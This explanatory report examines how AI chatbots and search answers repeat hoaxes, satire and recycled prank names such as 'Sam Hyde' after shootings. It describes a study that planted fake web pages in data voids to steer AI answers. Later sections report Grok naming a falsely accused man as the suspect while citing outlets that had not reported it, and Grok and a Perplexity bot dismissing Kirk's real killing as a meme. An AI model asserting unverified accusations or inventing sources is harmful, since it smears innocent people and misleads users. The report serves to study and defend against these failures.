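# Teaching AI models to recognize hoaxes, jokes and coordinated pranks in live information streams

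## How hoaxes and jokes reach an AI answer

Chatbots and search engines now answer many questions about current events by searching the web and passing the results to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results can all do this. Searching lets a model discuss events that happened after its training ended, but it also exposes the model to jokes and fabrications in the live information stream, the posts and pages that appear while an event is still unfolding. These systems have sometimes repeated pranks as news and sometimes described real events as jokes. Whether developers can teach models to tell the difference depends partly on the models and partly on how much of a joke's context remains when a model receives it.

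### Hoaxes, satire, rumors and pranks

A hoax is a falsehood that its author wants people to believe, whatever the motive. Satire can be just as false, but its author expects the intended readers to see that it isn't literal. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes them by whether the aim is to deceive or to ridicule. The same words can be a hoax or satire depending on the author's intent and the audience's knowledge, and a reader may find neither in the text itself.

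A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it, and it may turn out to be true, whereas a hoax is false by definition, as *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) points out. Both a hoax and a bystander's accurate report can therefore start as rumors.

A coordinated prank is a false claim that many people knowingly post or support together, as a joke, so that outsiders or machines will believe it. Pranksters often use a hoax name, which is a real or invented name that they falsely attach to one event after another. Software that treats repetition as confirmation can count fifty people posting the same joke as fifty witnesses.

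In *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use "fake news" broadly for anything that contradicts the facts, regardless of intent, including entertainment and satire. That is reasonable from the perspective of someone who has just acted on a wrong answer. But the wording also affects which remedies seem appropriate, as Jack argues about media manipulation in general in *Lexicon of Lies*. A chatbot can describe a satirical article as a joke and a rumor as unconfirmed, which is more fitting than labeling both "false".

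Satire can become a false report when another site copies it without its label. Suppose a humor site announces, under a banner that says "satire", that a town council has abolished Tuesdays. A second site copies the article without the banner and files it under "Local news", where new readers have no reason to suspect a joke. Under its *Satire Policy*, the fact-checking site Lead Stories would rate the copy "False" even though the original counts as satire. Such copying is common, and Digital Journal reports that the fact-checker PolitiFact found more than 100 websites publishing political satire out of context during the 2020 US campaign. AI systems have also repeated copied satire as fact. Google traced its 2024 AI answer about eating rocks to satire that a geological software company had republished.

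### From post to answer

A post starts out with most of its context attached. Visitors to the original page can see who published it and when, and they can read the replies, where somebody may have explained the joke. Lead Stories' staff read the comments to judge whether people are taking a story at face value. *Too many people think satirical news is real*, published in The Conversation, found that readers were less likely to believe or share a story labeled as satire. But some publishers make the label easy to miss. Poynter (2017) described a group of sites whose owner, Christopher Blair, put it in the page footer. The hoaxer Paul Horner left his clues in the body of the story, as absurd details that attentive readers could notice.

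The next step is indexing, in which a search engine finds the page and stores its contents. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page can appear in Google's AI features only if it is in the index and eligible for a snippet, the short extract under a search result. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) made up 56 false claims, published one web page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Fifteen of the pages were on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google, and none of those pages appeared in any answer. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's. A joke on an obscure new site may therefore not reach an AI answer until a better-established site copies it.

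Software also has to turn the page into plain text, either at this stage or when an AI system fetches the page later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts this conversion first in its outline of a practical retrieval system. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) adds that the process removes boilerplate, such as menus and other elements that repeat across a site, and cuts the remaining text into short chunks. Neither work is about satire, but the process could remove a disclaimer in a footer because it looks like boilerplate, and it may also remove a comment thread.

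When somebody asks a question, the system retrieves current text and passes it to the model that will write the answer. It usually rewrites the question first. Google's "query fan-out" sends several related searches at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also produces a search for the best herbicides. The system then ranks the results to decide which ones to use. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) write in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that standard pipelines rank documents purely by how closely their meaning matches the query and ignore who published them. A satirical article on the exact question asked would rank very high under that rule. Google says its AI features rely on its ordinary ranking and quality systems, so they should lose less information about the publisher at this step.

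On ordinary news, most mistakes start with retrieval. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. In 39% of the 1,497 wrong answers they classified, the chatbot had found nothing adequate, and in another 33% it had found a different source on the same topic with different details. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. All the questions came from genuine reports, so the study doesn't measure how often hoaxes get through. The results do suggest that models answer quite faithfully from whatever text they receive, which is a problem if that text is a joke.

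A long page rarely reaches the model whole. The search tool in *InfoAgent* (2025), a research system, splits each page into chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. Keyword matching picks out about 40 chunks, a second program narrows them to eight, and a third program narrows them to three. Only those three go to the model that writes an extract of the page. Each round favors passages that match the question, so Horner's absurd details, or a last line that reveals the joke, can easily drop out. Simpler systems pass on even less. In the most basic design described in Smirnov's *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026), the model gets a web address, a title and a snippet for each result, then chooses its sources and writes the answer in a single step. The address still gives some clue to the publisher, but the article's tone is mostly lost.

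Even when a cue reaches the model, the answer may leave it out. An ordinary results page lets people notice that a claim rests on a couple of blogs and a fringe forum, and Guerra and colleagues argue that a fluent answer hides those warning signs. In their experiment, 109 of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted material gave no hedge or warning. Five answers, all from Gemini, used the material without linking to the page. Answers can also lose dates and qualifiers, though Suzgun and colleagues found this uncommon. Muddled or outdated timeframes made up 1.8% of the errors, and lost or misapplied qualifiers (such as "enacted" for "proposed") another 1.5%. But their study used BBC articles, which carry clear dates, and a joke that has been reposted several times may not have one.

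Hoaxes and jokes can also reach an answer more slowly, through training data. Developers train a model on text they gathered earlier, and the model can then repeat a falsehood from that text without running a search. Training text gives the model only weak cues about who published a claim. Researchers have tried attaching web addresses to training documents, but *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes the resulting models as small proofs of concept. Training text preserves a joke's wording and some of its tone, but it may leave out the replies and the date.

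Suzgun and colleagues separated the two routes, training and live search, by switching search off. The chatbots' training had ended before the test fortnight began, and without search their accuracy fell from between 89 and 97% to between 51 and 61%. Blind guessing among five options would score 20%, so background knowledge helped. However, the chatbots get the day's facts through live search, which also brings in the day's hoaxes.

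Some observers worry more about the slow route, fearing that propagandists are "grooming" models by flooding the web with text. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), a study of Kremlin-linked disinformation, found little evidence for this. According to UTS (2025), the researchers tried 13 prompts on four chatbots. About 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The sample was small, but the study's explanation for those references, a shortage of credible material on the topic, fits what search engineers had noticed years before.

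### Data voids and the first hours

Such a shortage is called a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that one joke or hoax can dominate the results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Searches for the name returned mostly automated weather and property pages, and the researchers judged that anyone with a new website and a little search optimization could reach the first page of results. Companies can also be data voids. While checking an obscure Texas firm, the ProPublica reporter Justin Elliott found a website that claimed more than 850 employees and six oil-storage hubs around the world. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recalls briefly panicking that he had missed a major business. The site turned out to be fiction, and Google's AI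 answers were part of the feedback loop that made it seem real.

Most voids do little harm because hardly anyone searches there, but breaking news changes that within minutes. Almost nobody had looked up Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Then searches surged while reliable reporting was still scarce. Golebiewski and boyd describe how manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town, and then the gunman's name, to "Antifa", the far-left protest movement. Within hours, the manipulators had influenced the first page of results and the search box's automatic suggestions. Newsweek ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but the results page shortened the headline and cut off the attribution. No language model was involved, but the same loss occurs when an AI system selects passages.

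Guerra and colleagues offer some evidence that AI answers share the weakness. They compared five kinds of void, including newly coined terms, outdated terms and conspiracy questions. Overall, the planted page appeared in 31% of answers. Claims about a recent event were the most successful, with odds of success about 3.6 times the average for the five kinds. One such claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red.

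The events were mostly harmless ones such as exhibitions and conferences, and the researchers collected the answers 25 days after the pages went up, so this doesn't quite test the first hours. They also couldn't establish why recent events worked so well. One page did attach a nonsensical claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, and it reached only one answer in nine. That result is consistent with plentiful coverage closing a void, but one page isn't enough to confirm it.

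The experiment probably understates the danger from a coordinated prank in two ways. Its pages took up to two days to enter Google's index, while the Sutherland Springs manipulators, posting on big platforms, needed only hours. Also, only one page supported each false claim. The researchers expect that several pages on different sites could make a claim look corroborated, and a crowd of pranksters creates that appearance without extra effort.

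### Two errors and how to count them

An AI system can make two kinds of error on such a topic. False acceptance means repeating a hoax or joke as fact. False dismissal means calling a real event or a true report a hoax or joke, as a chatbot did when it described footage of the 2025 shooting of Charlie Kirk as a "meme edit". Xiong and colleagues consider the two errors unequally harmful, since false acceptance lets harm spread while false dismissal erodes trust. In an emergency, false dismissal could also put people in danger, because a person who hears that an evacuation order is a prank may stay put. A more suspicious system will generally make fewer false acceptances but more false dismissals, so any fair test has to count both.

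Researchers usually identify hoaxes with a detector, a program that flags posts it classifies as hoaxes. Recall is the share of all hoaxes that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hoaxes. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 50 are hoaxes, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the hoaxes and 90% of the true posts.

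| | Flagged as hoax | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaxes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True posts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 45 of 50 hoaxes, so its recall is 90%. But only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, so its precision is 32% and its F1 is about 0.47. The five hoaxes it misses are potential false acceptances, and the 95 true posts it flags are false dismissals. Precision is low because true posts outnumber hoaxes 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate on true posts produces more false alarms than correct ones. To reach 90% precision while still catching 45 hoaxes, the detector could raise only five false alarms, which means classifying about 99.5% of the true posts correctly.

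The same detector scores much higher on a test set of 500 hoaxes and 500 true posts, where it catches 450 hoaxes and raises 50 false alarms, for a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.90. A score from a balanced dataset therefore poorly predicts performance on a stream where hoaxes are rare, but is a better guide to performance in a data void where pranksters have posted about half the material. Accuracy is also misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 950 of the original 1,000 posts correctly.

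The table also treats every post as already known to be a hoax or true. In the first hours many are still rumors, and the table has no column for the best response to those, which is to say that nobody has confirmed them. F1 also doesn't show which error a detector tends to make. A cautious detector that caught only 16 of the 50 hoaxes and wrongly flagged two true posts would also score 0.47.

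## The record of false names after shootings and disasters

Pranksters were spreading false names after attacks and accidents long before chatbots could repeat them. Sam Hyde's name has the longest record. Pranksters have blamed the American comedian for shootings since 2015, and also for an explosion, a pandemic and the leak of a video game. Fact-checkers have documented how the joke changes from one event to the next. But they mostly write about hoaxes that spread, so their archives can't show how many such posts fail to spread.

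### Sam Hyde

Hyde co-founded the sketch comedy group Million Dollar Extreme. The channel Adult Swim canceled the group's series in 2016 after critics accused it of promoting racism, sexism and bigotry.

Accounts of the joke's origin differ. *Sam Hyde Is The Shooter Hoaxes*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, begins with an anonymous 4chan post on November 27, 2015, the day of a shooting at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs. *Whenever there's a mass shooting, trolls blame comedian Sam Hyde* (Hathaway, 2018) begins nearly two months earlier, with the shooting at Umpqua Community College in Oregon. Somebody faked a screenshot of a Vice News post naming Hyde, and Million Dollar Extreme's Twitter account shared it. According to the BBC's *Las Vegas*, CNN also mistakenly used Hyde's picture in its coverage of the Umpqua shooting, so the November post can't have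 been the first. Mic's *Neither Robert Kinnison Nor Sam Hyde Killed Alton Sterling in Baton Rouge* (2016) dates 4chan's interest in Hyde to late 2013, but gives no example of anyone calling him a gunman that early.

At least some of the early activity was a coordinated prank on newsrooms. According to the International Business Times, BuzzFeed journalist Ryan Broderick warned during the Umpqua shooting that 4chan members were opening fake Twitter accounts to point reporters to false suspects.

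In 2016, Hyde told BuzzFeed News that the white supremacist website The Daily Stormer had started the joke as antisemitic bullying. Larsen (2018) repeated the claim in *Is Sam Hyde The YouTube HQ Shooter?* That explanation is hard to reconcile with the retweet by Hyde's group, or with the $5,000 he pledged in 2017 to the legal defense of the website's founder. Hathaway had the impression that Hyde found the whole thing hilarious, but Hyde told Forbes that the authorities had questioned him because of it and that pranksters had tricked his friends and relatives into thinking he was a suspect.

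The most common picture used in the joke shows Hyde with blond hair, glasses, a black shirt and a rifle. Many others come from his years of sketch comedy. Mic described trolls altering the pictures to suit the event, presenting Hyde as a racist after a hate crime and a deranged loner after a rampage.

By June 2016 Forbes had counted more than a dozen shootings blamed on the comedian Sam Hyde since October 2015. Wilson (2020), in *Comedian Sam Hyde Not 'Behind' Spread of Coronavirus*, quotes that count while debunking a Facebook post about the "international chemical-warfare terrorist" Samuel Whitcomb Hyde. Later in 2020 pranksters blamed him for the explosion in Beirut. In 2022 they presented him as a Ukrainian fighter pilot, "Samuyil Hyde", and as the person who leaked an unreleased Grand Theft Auto game.

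After a school shooting in Nashville in March 2023, posts falsely named the shooter as "Samantha Hyde", a variant of the "Sam Hyde" meme. Tuquero, in *Another false 'Sam Hyde' meme circulates after Nashville, Tennessee, shooting*, found that the posts also used a photograph of a Pennsylvania resident, who said in a TikTok video that he was not involved. In September 2024, an X user claimed that the gunman at Apalachee High School in Georgia was a "non-binary trans girl" named Samantha Hyde. The authorities had identified a 14-year-old boy, and Tuquero (2024), in *'Samantha Hyde' was not the Apalachee High School shooter*, found no official statement that he was nonbinary or transgender.

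Other variants make the name sound local, as Schenk (2025) notes in *Samuel Hyde Is NOT The Shooter At Florida State University*. Malashenko (2025) reports in *'Samuel Haider' Is NOT Suspected Shooter In Graz* that the false name after a June 2025 shooting in Graz, Austria, was "Samuel Haider".

Several false names for the shooter circulated within a day of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025. Chatbots also gave false answers about the killing. *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) found one X user who blamed "Palestinian sympathizer Sam Hyde" and another who blamed "Samuel Hackmann" and attached a video of Hyde from 2020. A third user blamed "Samden Hindenburg", supposedly a pagan fundamentalist refugee from Ukraine, and later added a reply indicating that it was a joke (Schenk,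 2025, *Samden Hindenberg Did NOT Shoot Charlie Kirk*).

The Samuel Hyde joke was still fooling people a year later. On September 2, 2026, a gunman killed two people at a Minneapolis apartment building and died at the scene. The same day, an X account called Channel6ixNEWS said Minneapolis police had identified the body as 31-year-old Samantha Hyde, a trans woman who previously went by Samuel. Payne (2026) concluded in *Suspect In Minneapolis Mass Shooting Was NOT Trans Shooter Samantha Hyde* that somebody had edited the accompanying picture to smooth the skin, soften the jaw and add blond hair and bangs. The glasses, weapon and woodland setting still matched the familiar pictures of Hyde. Local news organizations, citing law enforcement sources, named a 35-year-old man, and officials had identified the gunman by the next day, according to MPR News' *Officials ID suspect, 2 killed in mass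 shooting at Minneapolis apartment complex* (2026).

Timestamps show how long one copy of the Minneapolis post went uncorrected. Red Badger (2026), a user of the conservative forum Free Republic, pasted the text into the thread *Minneapolis Police have positively identified the corpse of the suspected shooter as*, with nothing to suggest a joke. Eight minutes later a reader asked whether there had been two shootings. After another nine minutes Red Badger admitted having been fooled, then asked the moderators to delete the thread, saying the post had turned up in a Twitter feed and "looked real". Other users were still commenting 50 minutes after that request. People who opened the thread could read the correction below the claim, but software that stripped out the comments would have kept only the claim.

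### Sahil Omar

Unlike Hyde, Sahil Omar isn't a real person. From late 2023, social media users blamed him for an explosion at the Rainbow Bridge border crossing in Niagara Falls, a shooting at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and an explosion in Fort Worth, Texas, that injured 21 people. In February 2024 they blamed him for the shooting at the Super Bowl parade in Kansas City. The posts usually described him as a 44-year-old migrant. The news agency AFP linked them to efforts to blame immigrants for crime and to criticize President Joe Biden over illegal immigration.

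The fact-checking site Snopes files its article on the Kansas City claim in a collection called *Sam Hyde Hoax*. In both hoaxes, people attach a familiar name to each new event before the facts are out, but the political content differs. Pranksters have presented Hyde as a white supremacist, a Palestinian sympathizer, a refugee and a trans woman, so the joke depends on his name rather than on any particular politics. In the Omar hoax, the accusation against migrants stays the same, and another foreign-sounding name would probably have worked as well.

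### When newsrooms and search engines fell for it

Most of these posts fool only a few people. Mic found that the usual victims were Twitter users who were searching through hashtags and reacting instantly, and Hathaway observed that the Hyde posts die down once officials release the real name. Occasionally, though, a trusted institution has spread a false name to a large audience.

In July 2013, six days after Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco's airport, an anchor at the Bay Area television station KTVU read out four names as those of the pilots. All four were invented names that formed racist puns, which became obvious when spoken. KTVU had called the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency investigating the crash, where a summer intern confirmed the names. The agency apologized and said the intern had acted without authority. The station also apologized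 and admitted that its staff had not read the names aloud beforehand or asked what position the person who confirmed them held.

CNN broadcast Hyde's name on November 5, 2017, after the church shooting in Sutherland Springs, which manipulators were also tying to "Antifa" in search results. Representative Vicente Gonzalez of Texas, whose district was nearby, told the network, "Apparently his name was released as Sam Hyde." His press secretary later explained that a Univision producer had given Gonzalez the name while he was waiting to go on air there, before the authorities had identified anyone. According to MyRGV's *Valley lawmaker latest to fall for internet hoax*, she added that he didn't follow memes and deeply regretted the mistake. PolitiFact later wrote that he had fallen for a bogus post. If the press secretary was right, he may never have seen one and was instead repeating a name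 he had heard from a newsroom, which sounded more official each time someone passed it on.

After a gunman killed 58 people at a music festival in Las Vegas on October 1, 2017, 4chan users named the wrong man as the shooter. People who searched for his name the next morning saw a 4chan thread accusing him in Google's "Top Stories" box, which did not need a journalist to repeat the claim before showing it. A private person's name is usually a data void, a search term with so little reliable material about it that a false accusation can rank near the top. Google said that the thread had appeared for a small number of queries and that its software had replaced it within hours.

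These episodes complicate the usual advice to rely on reputable sources, because CNN and a federal agency would have ranked near the top of any sensible list. In both cases the mistake came from how the information reached the source, which is hard to see from a transcript or a headline.

Institutions may have become harder to fool. Hathaway thought that by 2018 the authorities knew about the Hyde joke, and that its purpose had shifted from tricking news outlets to making people angry about obvious misinformation. But the joke can still fool a person or software encountering it for the first time.

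### What the posts have in common

The typical post has five features: a stock name, a ready photograph, a claimed source, a political label, and publication before the police have named anyone. Not every post has all five, as these examples of the Hyde joke show.

| Event | Name posted | Claimed source | Description attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA shooting, June 2016 | Sam Hyde | Associated Press | White supremacist |
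| Parkland school shooting, February 2018 | Sam Hyde | Local police | Former teacher |
| Graz school shooting, June 2025 | Samuel Haider | Survivors | Former student |
| Annunciation school shooting, August 2025 | Sam Hyde | None | Angry about "LGBTQ propaganda" |
| Charlie Kirk shooting, September 2025 | Samden Hindenburg | None | Refugee from Ukraine |
| Minneapolis apartment shooting, September 2026 | Samantha Hyde | City police | Trans woman |

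Some posts include details silly enough to give the joke away. *Sam Hyde Is NOT The Shooter At Annunciation Catholic School in Minneapolis* (Schenk, 2025) reports that the Annunciation post also said Hyde was in a firefight with the governor of Minnesota. Other posts are restrained. After the Florida State University shooting in April 2025, an X user mentioned "claims" that the shooter was Samuel Hyde and added that nothing was officially verified yet. Careful reporters hedge the same way, so a detector that treated hedging as a sign of honesty would have misjudged this post.

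The claimed source is more useful because somebody can check it. Checking is easiest when the post names a particular police force or news agency, and harder when the source is something most people can't consult afterwards, such as a police scanner. *Sam Hyde Is NOT The Shooter At The El Paso Walmart* (Schenk, 2019) describes trolls citing police scanners after the 2019 shooting. Hoaxers can also fake an official. After the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, Malashenko (2025) debunked a video of a supposed police spokesperson who didn't appear in the original footage of the press conference.

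After a shooting at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon, on October 15, 2026, an X user wrote that police had "confirmed the identity" of the shooter, gave a full name and asked people to spread it. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories watched the police press conference, where the chief said only that the suspect was a 16-year-old resident. They then searched the police department's X account, Google News and Yahoo News, and found no report that police had released the name. The Washington Post identified a different person the next day.

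A truthful post about a confirmed suspect could have used almost the same words, so the text alone gives a language model little evidence about whether this one is true. A model that can look up the press conference has nearly everything it needs, because it can check what the police had and hadn't announced.

The real name may take time to emerge. It took about a day in Bend and Minneapolis. At Brown it took five days, during which online accusers blamed a man who had nothing to do with the attack.

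### Jokes, smears and honest mistakes

The Hyde posts are an in-joke among people who recognize them. When a fake report blamed Hyde for the Beirut explosion, one person replied that his kill count was now higher than Genghis Khan's. Pranksters also reuse the same fake victims. After an attack on a concert in Manchester, they posted pictures of a YouTube food reviewer known as Review Brah and said he was missing. He released a video titled "I am alive", but pranksters used his picture again after the shootings in Las Vegas and Sutherland Springs.

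A smear, by contrast, is meant to make some group look guilty. The Omar posts fit that description, as does the claim that the real gunman in the Kirk shooting was a 77-year-old member of the Utah Democratic Party. One X user attributed that claim to Fox News in a post with more than 992,000 views. The falsely accused man was a retired banker who had been in Toronto. Abels and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the rumor may have begun with an account impersonating a Fox affiliate.

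False names given as jokes can also smear a group. After the Las Vegas shooting in 2017, some users named the gunman as Samir al-Hajeed or Samir al-Hajib and described him as a convert to Islam. Bustle explained both names as variations on Sam Hyde. The Santa Monica Observer, a news website, ran a story on the supposed convert and changed its headline after the authorities named the real attacker. Snopes (2017) found that a Twitter user reused the first name after the Sutherland Springs shooting, attaching it to two old clips of Hyde. A reader who knew the meme might have laughed, but to anyone else the claim was an accusation against Muslims. The Minneapolis post about a "trans woman" can likewise be read as a joke by people who know the meme and as an accusation against trans people by everyone else.

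Some false names probably start as mistakes. According to Snopes, rumors after the Sutherland Springs shooting named as the gunman a local man whose wife and three children were among those shot. Somebody may well have heard his name in connection with the attack and misunderstood. In Utah, people shared authentic videos of officers leading away a man whom police had detained and later released, but they drew the wrong conclusion from the footage.

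AI image tools have become another source of false names. In January 2026 bystanders filmed a masked immigration agent fatally shooting a woman in Minneapolis, and social media users then circulated AI-generated pictures of the agent without his mask. Some gave the invented face a name that belonged to a gun shop owner in Missouri, who told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota, as Tuquero (2026) reports in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*. Whoever made the pictures knew they were artificial, but many people who shared them may not have.

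The kind of falsehood matters for a full explanation. An AI system can tell a user that Hyde is a comedian and the subject of a long-running joke, that nobody has found a Sahil Omar, or that police detained a man and let him go. In the first hours it doesn't need to identify the kind, because "The police have not named a suspect" is a correct answer in every case.

### Would a list of hoax names help?

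One simple remedy is a list of names that pranksters have used before. When a listed name appears in posts about a new attack, the system withholds it or attaches a warning. The list could draw on Lead Stories and Snopes, which both group their fact checks of the Hyde joke together. It works within seconds, before anyone has fact-checked the new claim, and flagging Hyde's name would almost always be correct. An exact match would have caught the name that Gonzalez gave CNN.

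Variant spellings make Hyde's name hard to filter. The posts described so far contain twelve forms of it: Sam, Samuel, Samuel Whitcomb, Samantha and Samuyil Hyde, Samantha Hydella, Samson Hidy, Samuel Haider, Samuel Hackmann, Samden Hindenburg, Samir al-Hajeed and Samir al-Hajib. Samantha Hydella and Samson Hidy are jokes that Hathaway records from the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A list containing only "Sam Hyde" matches one form, and a rule that accepts any first name starting with "Sam" before the surname Hyde matches five. Extending the rule to any surname that starts with H, ignoring the prefix "al-", catches all twelve, but it would also flag every Samuel Harris and Samantha Hill in the news and would still miss Sahil Omar.

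Pranksters can also use Hyde's photograph without his name. After the Parkland shooting, a parody account gave nearly the correct name of the suspect but attached a photograph of Hyde. Only a system that compared images could have caught the hoax.

The biggest gap in a list of known hoax names is new names. Somebody has to notice a hoax name before adding it, so the list always misses the first use. Lead Stories checked three false accusations between October 16 and 19, 2026, and none used Hyde's name or Omar's. One used the name that police had supposedly confirmed in Bend. Another accompanied a photograph of an unrelated person, taken from a Virginia sheriff's website and passed off as the Bend suspect. The third blamed a sheriff's deputy for a fatal car ramming in Wichita, Kansas, which the sheriff's office denied. Adding these names afterwards would do little good unless pranksters reused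 them, and it would leave innocent people on a list of suspicious names. Software that compares new posts with existing fact checks can match them despite some rewording, but it also needs an earlier case.

Finding Sam Hyde's name on a page doesn't show what the page claims. Debunking articles contain his name at least as often as hoaxes do. *Trump Shooter Sam Hyde*, a spam page on a Georgia State University web address, strings together scraps of text about hoaxes, including part of a PolitiFact debunking. A filter that blocked every page containing his name would discard the fact checks along with the hoaxes, while a filter that trusted university addresses might let the spam through.

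A system can also make the opposite error and reject a true report because a real suspect has a name on its list of hoax names. Real people could plausibly be called Sam Hyde or Sahil Omar. If police arrested a man called Samuel Hyde, a system that blocked the name would label an accurate police statement a prank, and it might be more confident the more often it had seen the joke. Shared names also cause trouble for people who aren't suspects. After a fatal shooting in Twin Falls, Idaho, in August 2026, conspiracy theorists on Facebook targeted people who happened to have the suspect's name, according to KEZJ's *After Twin Falls Shooting the Moon Bats Emerge* (2026).

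It is therefore safer to treat a match with the list as a reason to check the name than as proof that it is false. When a post gives a listed name, the system could look for the police statement or news report that the post cites and, if it finds none, say that no name is confirmed. That check would be just as useful for unlisted names, as the Bend case shows, so the list mainly saves time. The system would also have to decide whose confirmation to accept. If it accepted any official or major broadcaster, it would have accepted the false names aired on KTVU and CNN. Requiring a public police announcement would have excluded those names, but it would also have delayed the correct name in Bend, which The Washington Post published from unnamed sources before the police released it.

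## What chatbots said after the Kirk and Bondi Beach attacks

Reporters documented dozens of false chatbot answers about two attacks in late 2025. On September 10, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University, and on December 14, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi Beach. Most of the false answers came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so its mistakes are easier to find than those in private chats.

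### The wrong man in Utah

Michael Mallinson, the retired Toronto banker whom X users falsely accused of the Kirk shooting, resembled a man whom police had briefly detained. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces the rumor to an X account called Fox 11 Reno, which posed as a Fox affiliate in Nevada. Until late 2024, the account had used a different name and posted only in Spanish. It was apparently meant to send people to a website that earned money from ads, so this hoax, unlike the Sam Hyde joke, was probably intended to make money.

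Other X users repeated the claim and cited "Fox" as their source. One post, which called Mallinson the shooter and a registered Democrat, received nearly 3 million views. According to CBC News' *'I feel violated'*, his daughter phoned at about 6 p.m., while he was napping, and told him to delete his social media.

Grok also repeated the claim, writing in one reply that "the suspect, Michael Mallinson, was apprehended at the scene". Another reply, quoted in NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025), cited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". The claim was an anonymous rumor, and none of those outlets had named Mallinson as the suspect. The mention of Fox probably came from the hoax, since other people had already called its fake local station "Fox News" in their posts. The hoax doesn't explain the mentions of CNN and The New York Times,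 which Grok may have made up.

In the same reply, Grok said that a picture from the scene appeared to show Mallinson. Schenk (2025), in *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match Image*, compared the pictures that day and noticed that the detained man had a distinctive chin dimple that Mallinson lacked. Schenk also found a LinkedIn profile that placed Mallinson in Toronto, and reported that the authorities hadn't identified anyone. Grok could have answered correctly by reporting only that the authorities hadn't identified anyone. It came close in some other replies, where it called the link to Mallinson unconfirmed or discredited, so users who asked about him could get opposite answers from the same chatbot.

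CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the authorities named Tyler Robinson, but didn't specify how many named Mallinson. Grok eventually posted that it had identified the wrong person, but other posts with the wrong name and face were already circulating by then. Even after Utah's governor announced Robinson's name on September 12, Grok gave conflicting answers about his politics. One reply called him a registered Republican, but voter records showed no party affiliation.

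### A real killing described as a meme

Grok also made the opposite error, dismissing real footage as fake. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes an exchange that began soon after videos of the shooting appeared on X. A user asked whether Kirk could have survived. Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and would survive easily. When another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck, Grok called the clip a meme video with edited effects, and it repeated this to a third user.

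In a separate reply, Grok noted that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still called what the user was asking about a meme. Better search results wouldn't have fixed that answer, because the model already had the right facts and dismissed them.

Grok's errors continued after the corrections. Engadget found that by Thursday morning, the day after the shooting, Grok's replies seemed to acknowledge Kirk's death, though they still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video. But Futurism found a reply from the same morning claiming that he was alive and that no credible reports confirmed his death. CBS News counted a dozen replies that day saying Kirk was alive. Other replies called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax" or said that reports of his death "remain conflicting".

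X didn't answer reporters' questions about these replies, so the cause is uncertain. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for responsible AI at Penn State University, suggested to CBS that chatbots tend to produce whatever seems likely and may have drawn on posts questioning the death. This tendency could also explain the tone, since most of what people had written about Kirk before that day described a living man who argued with hecklers. The phrase "faced tougher crowds", also from the first reply, fits that description.

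Another Grok reply called the video "edited or staged satire from a sarcasm account". If the account usually posted jokes, Grok may have judged the footage by who had posted it. Knowing the publisher is one of the best ways to recognize satire, but a comedian can also share a real video.

Perplexity, an AI search company, ran a similar bot on X. On September 11 the bot told a user that a post contained misinformation because Kirk was "still alive". It also described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on the death was fabricated. Perplexity told CBS News that the bot lacked improvements the company had made to its other technology, and removed the bot from X.

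Google's mistakes were treating false claims as true. Late on Thursday, its AI Overview for searches about the last person to ask Kirk a question wrongly called that person the FBI's person of interest. The error was gone by Friday morning. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed context. That is plausible, since many stories mentioned both the questioner's name and the manhunt.

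A second AI Overview claimed that Kirk had been added in 2024 to Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian database of supposed enemies. NewsGuard searched the database and didn't find him. Pro-Kremlin sources cited the AI Overview as evidence for the claim. Google said this overview had violated its policies.

### The invented hero of Bondi Beach

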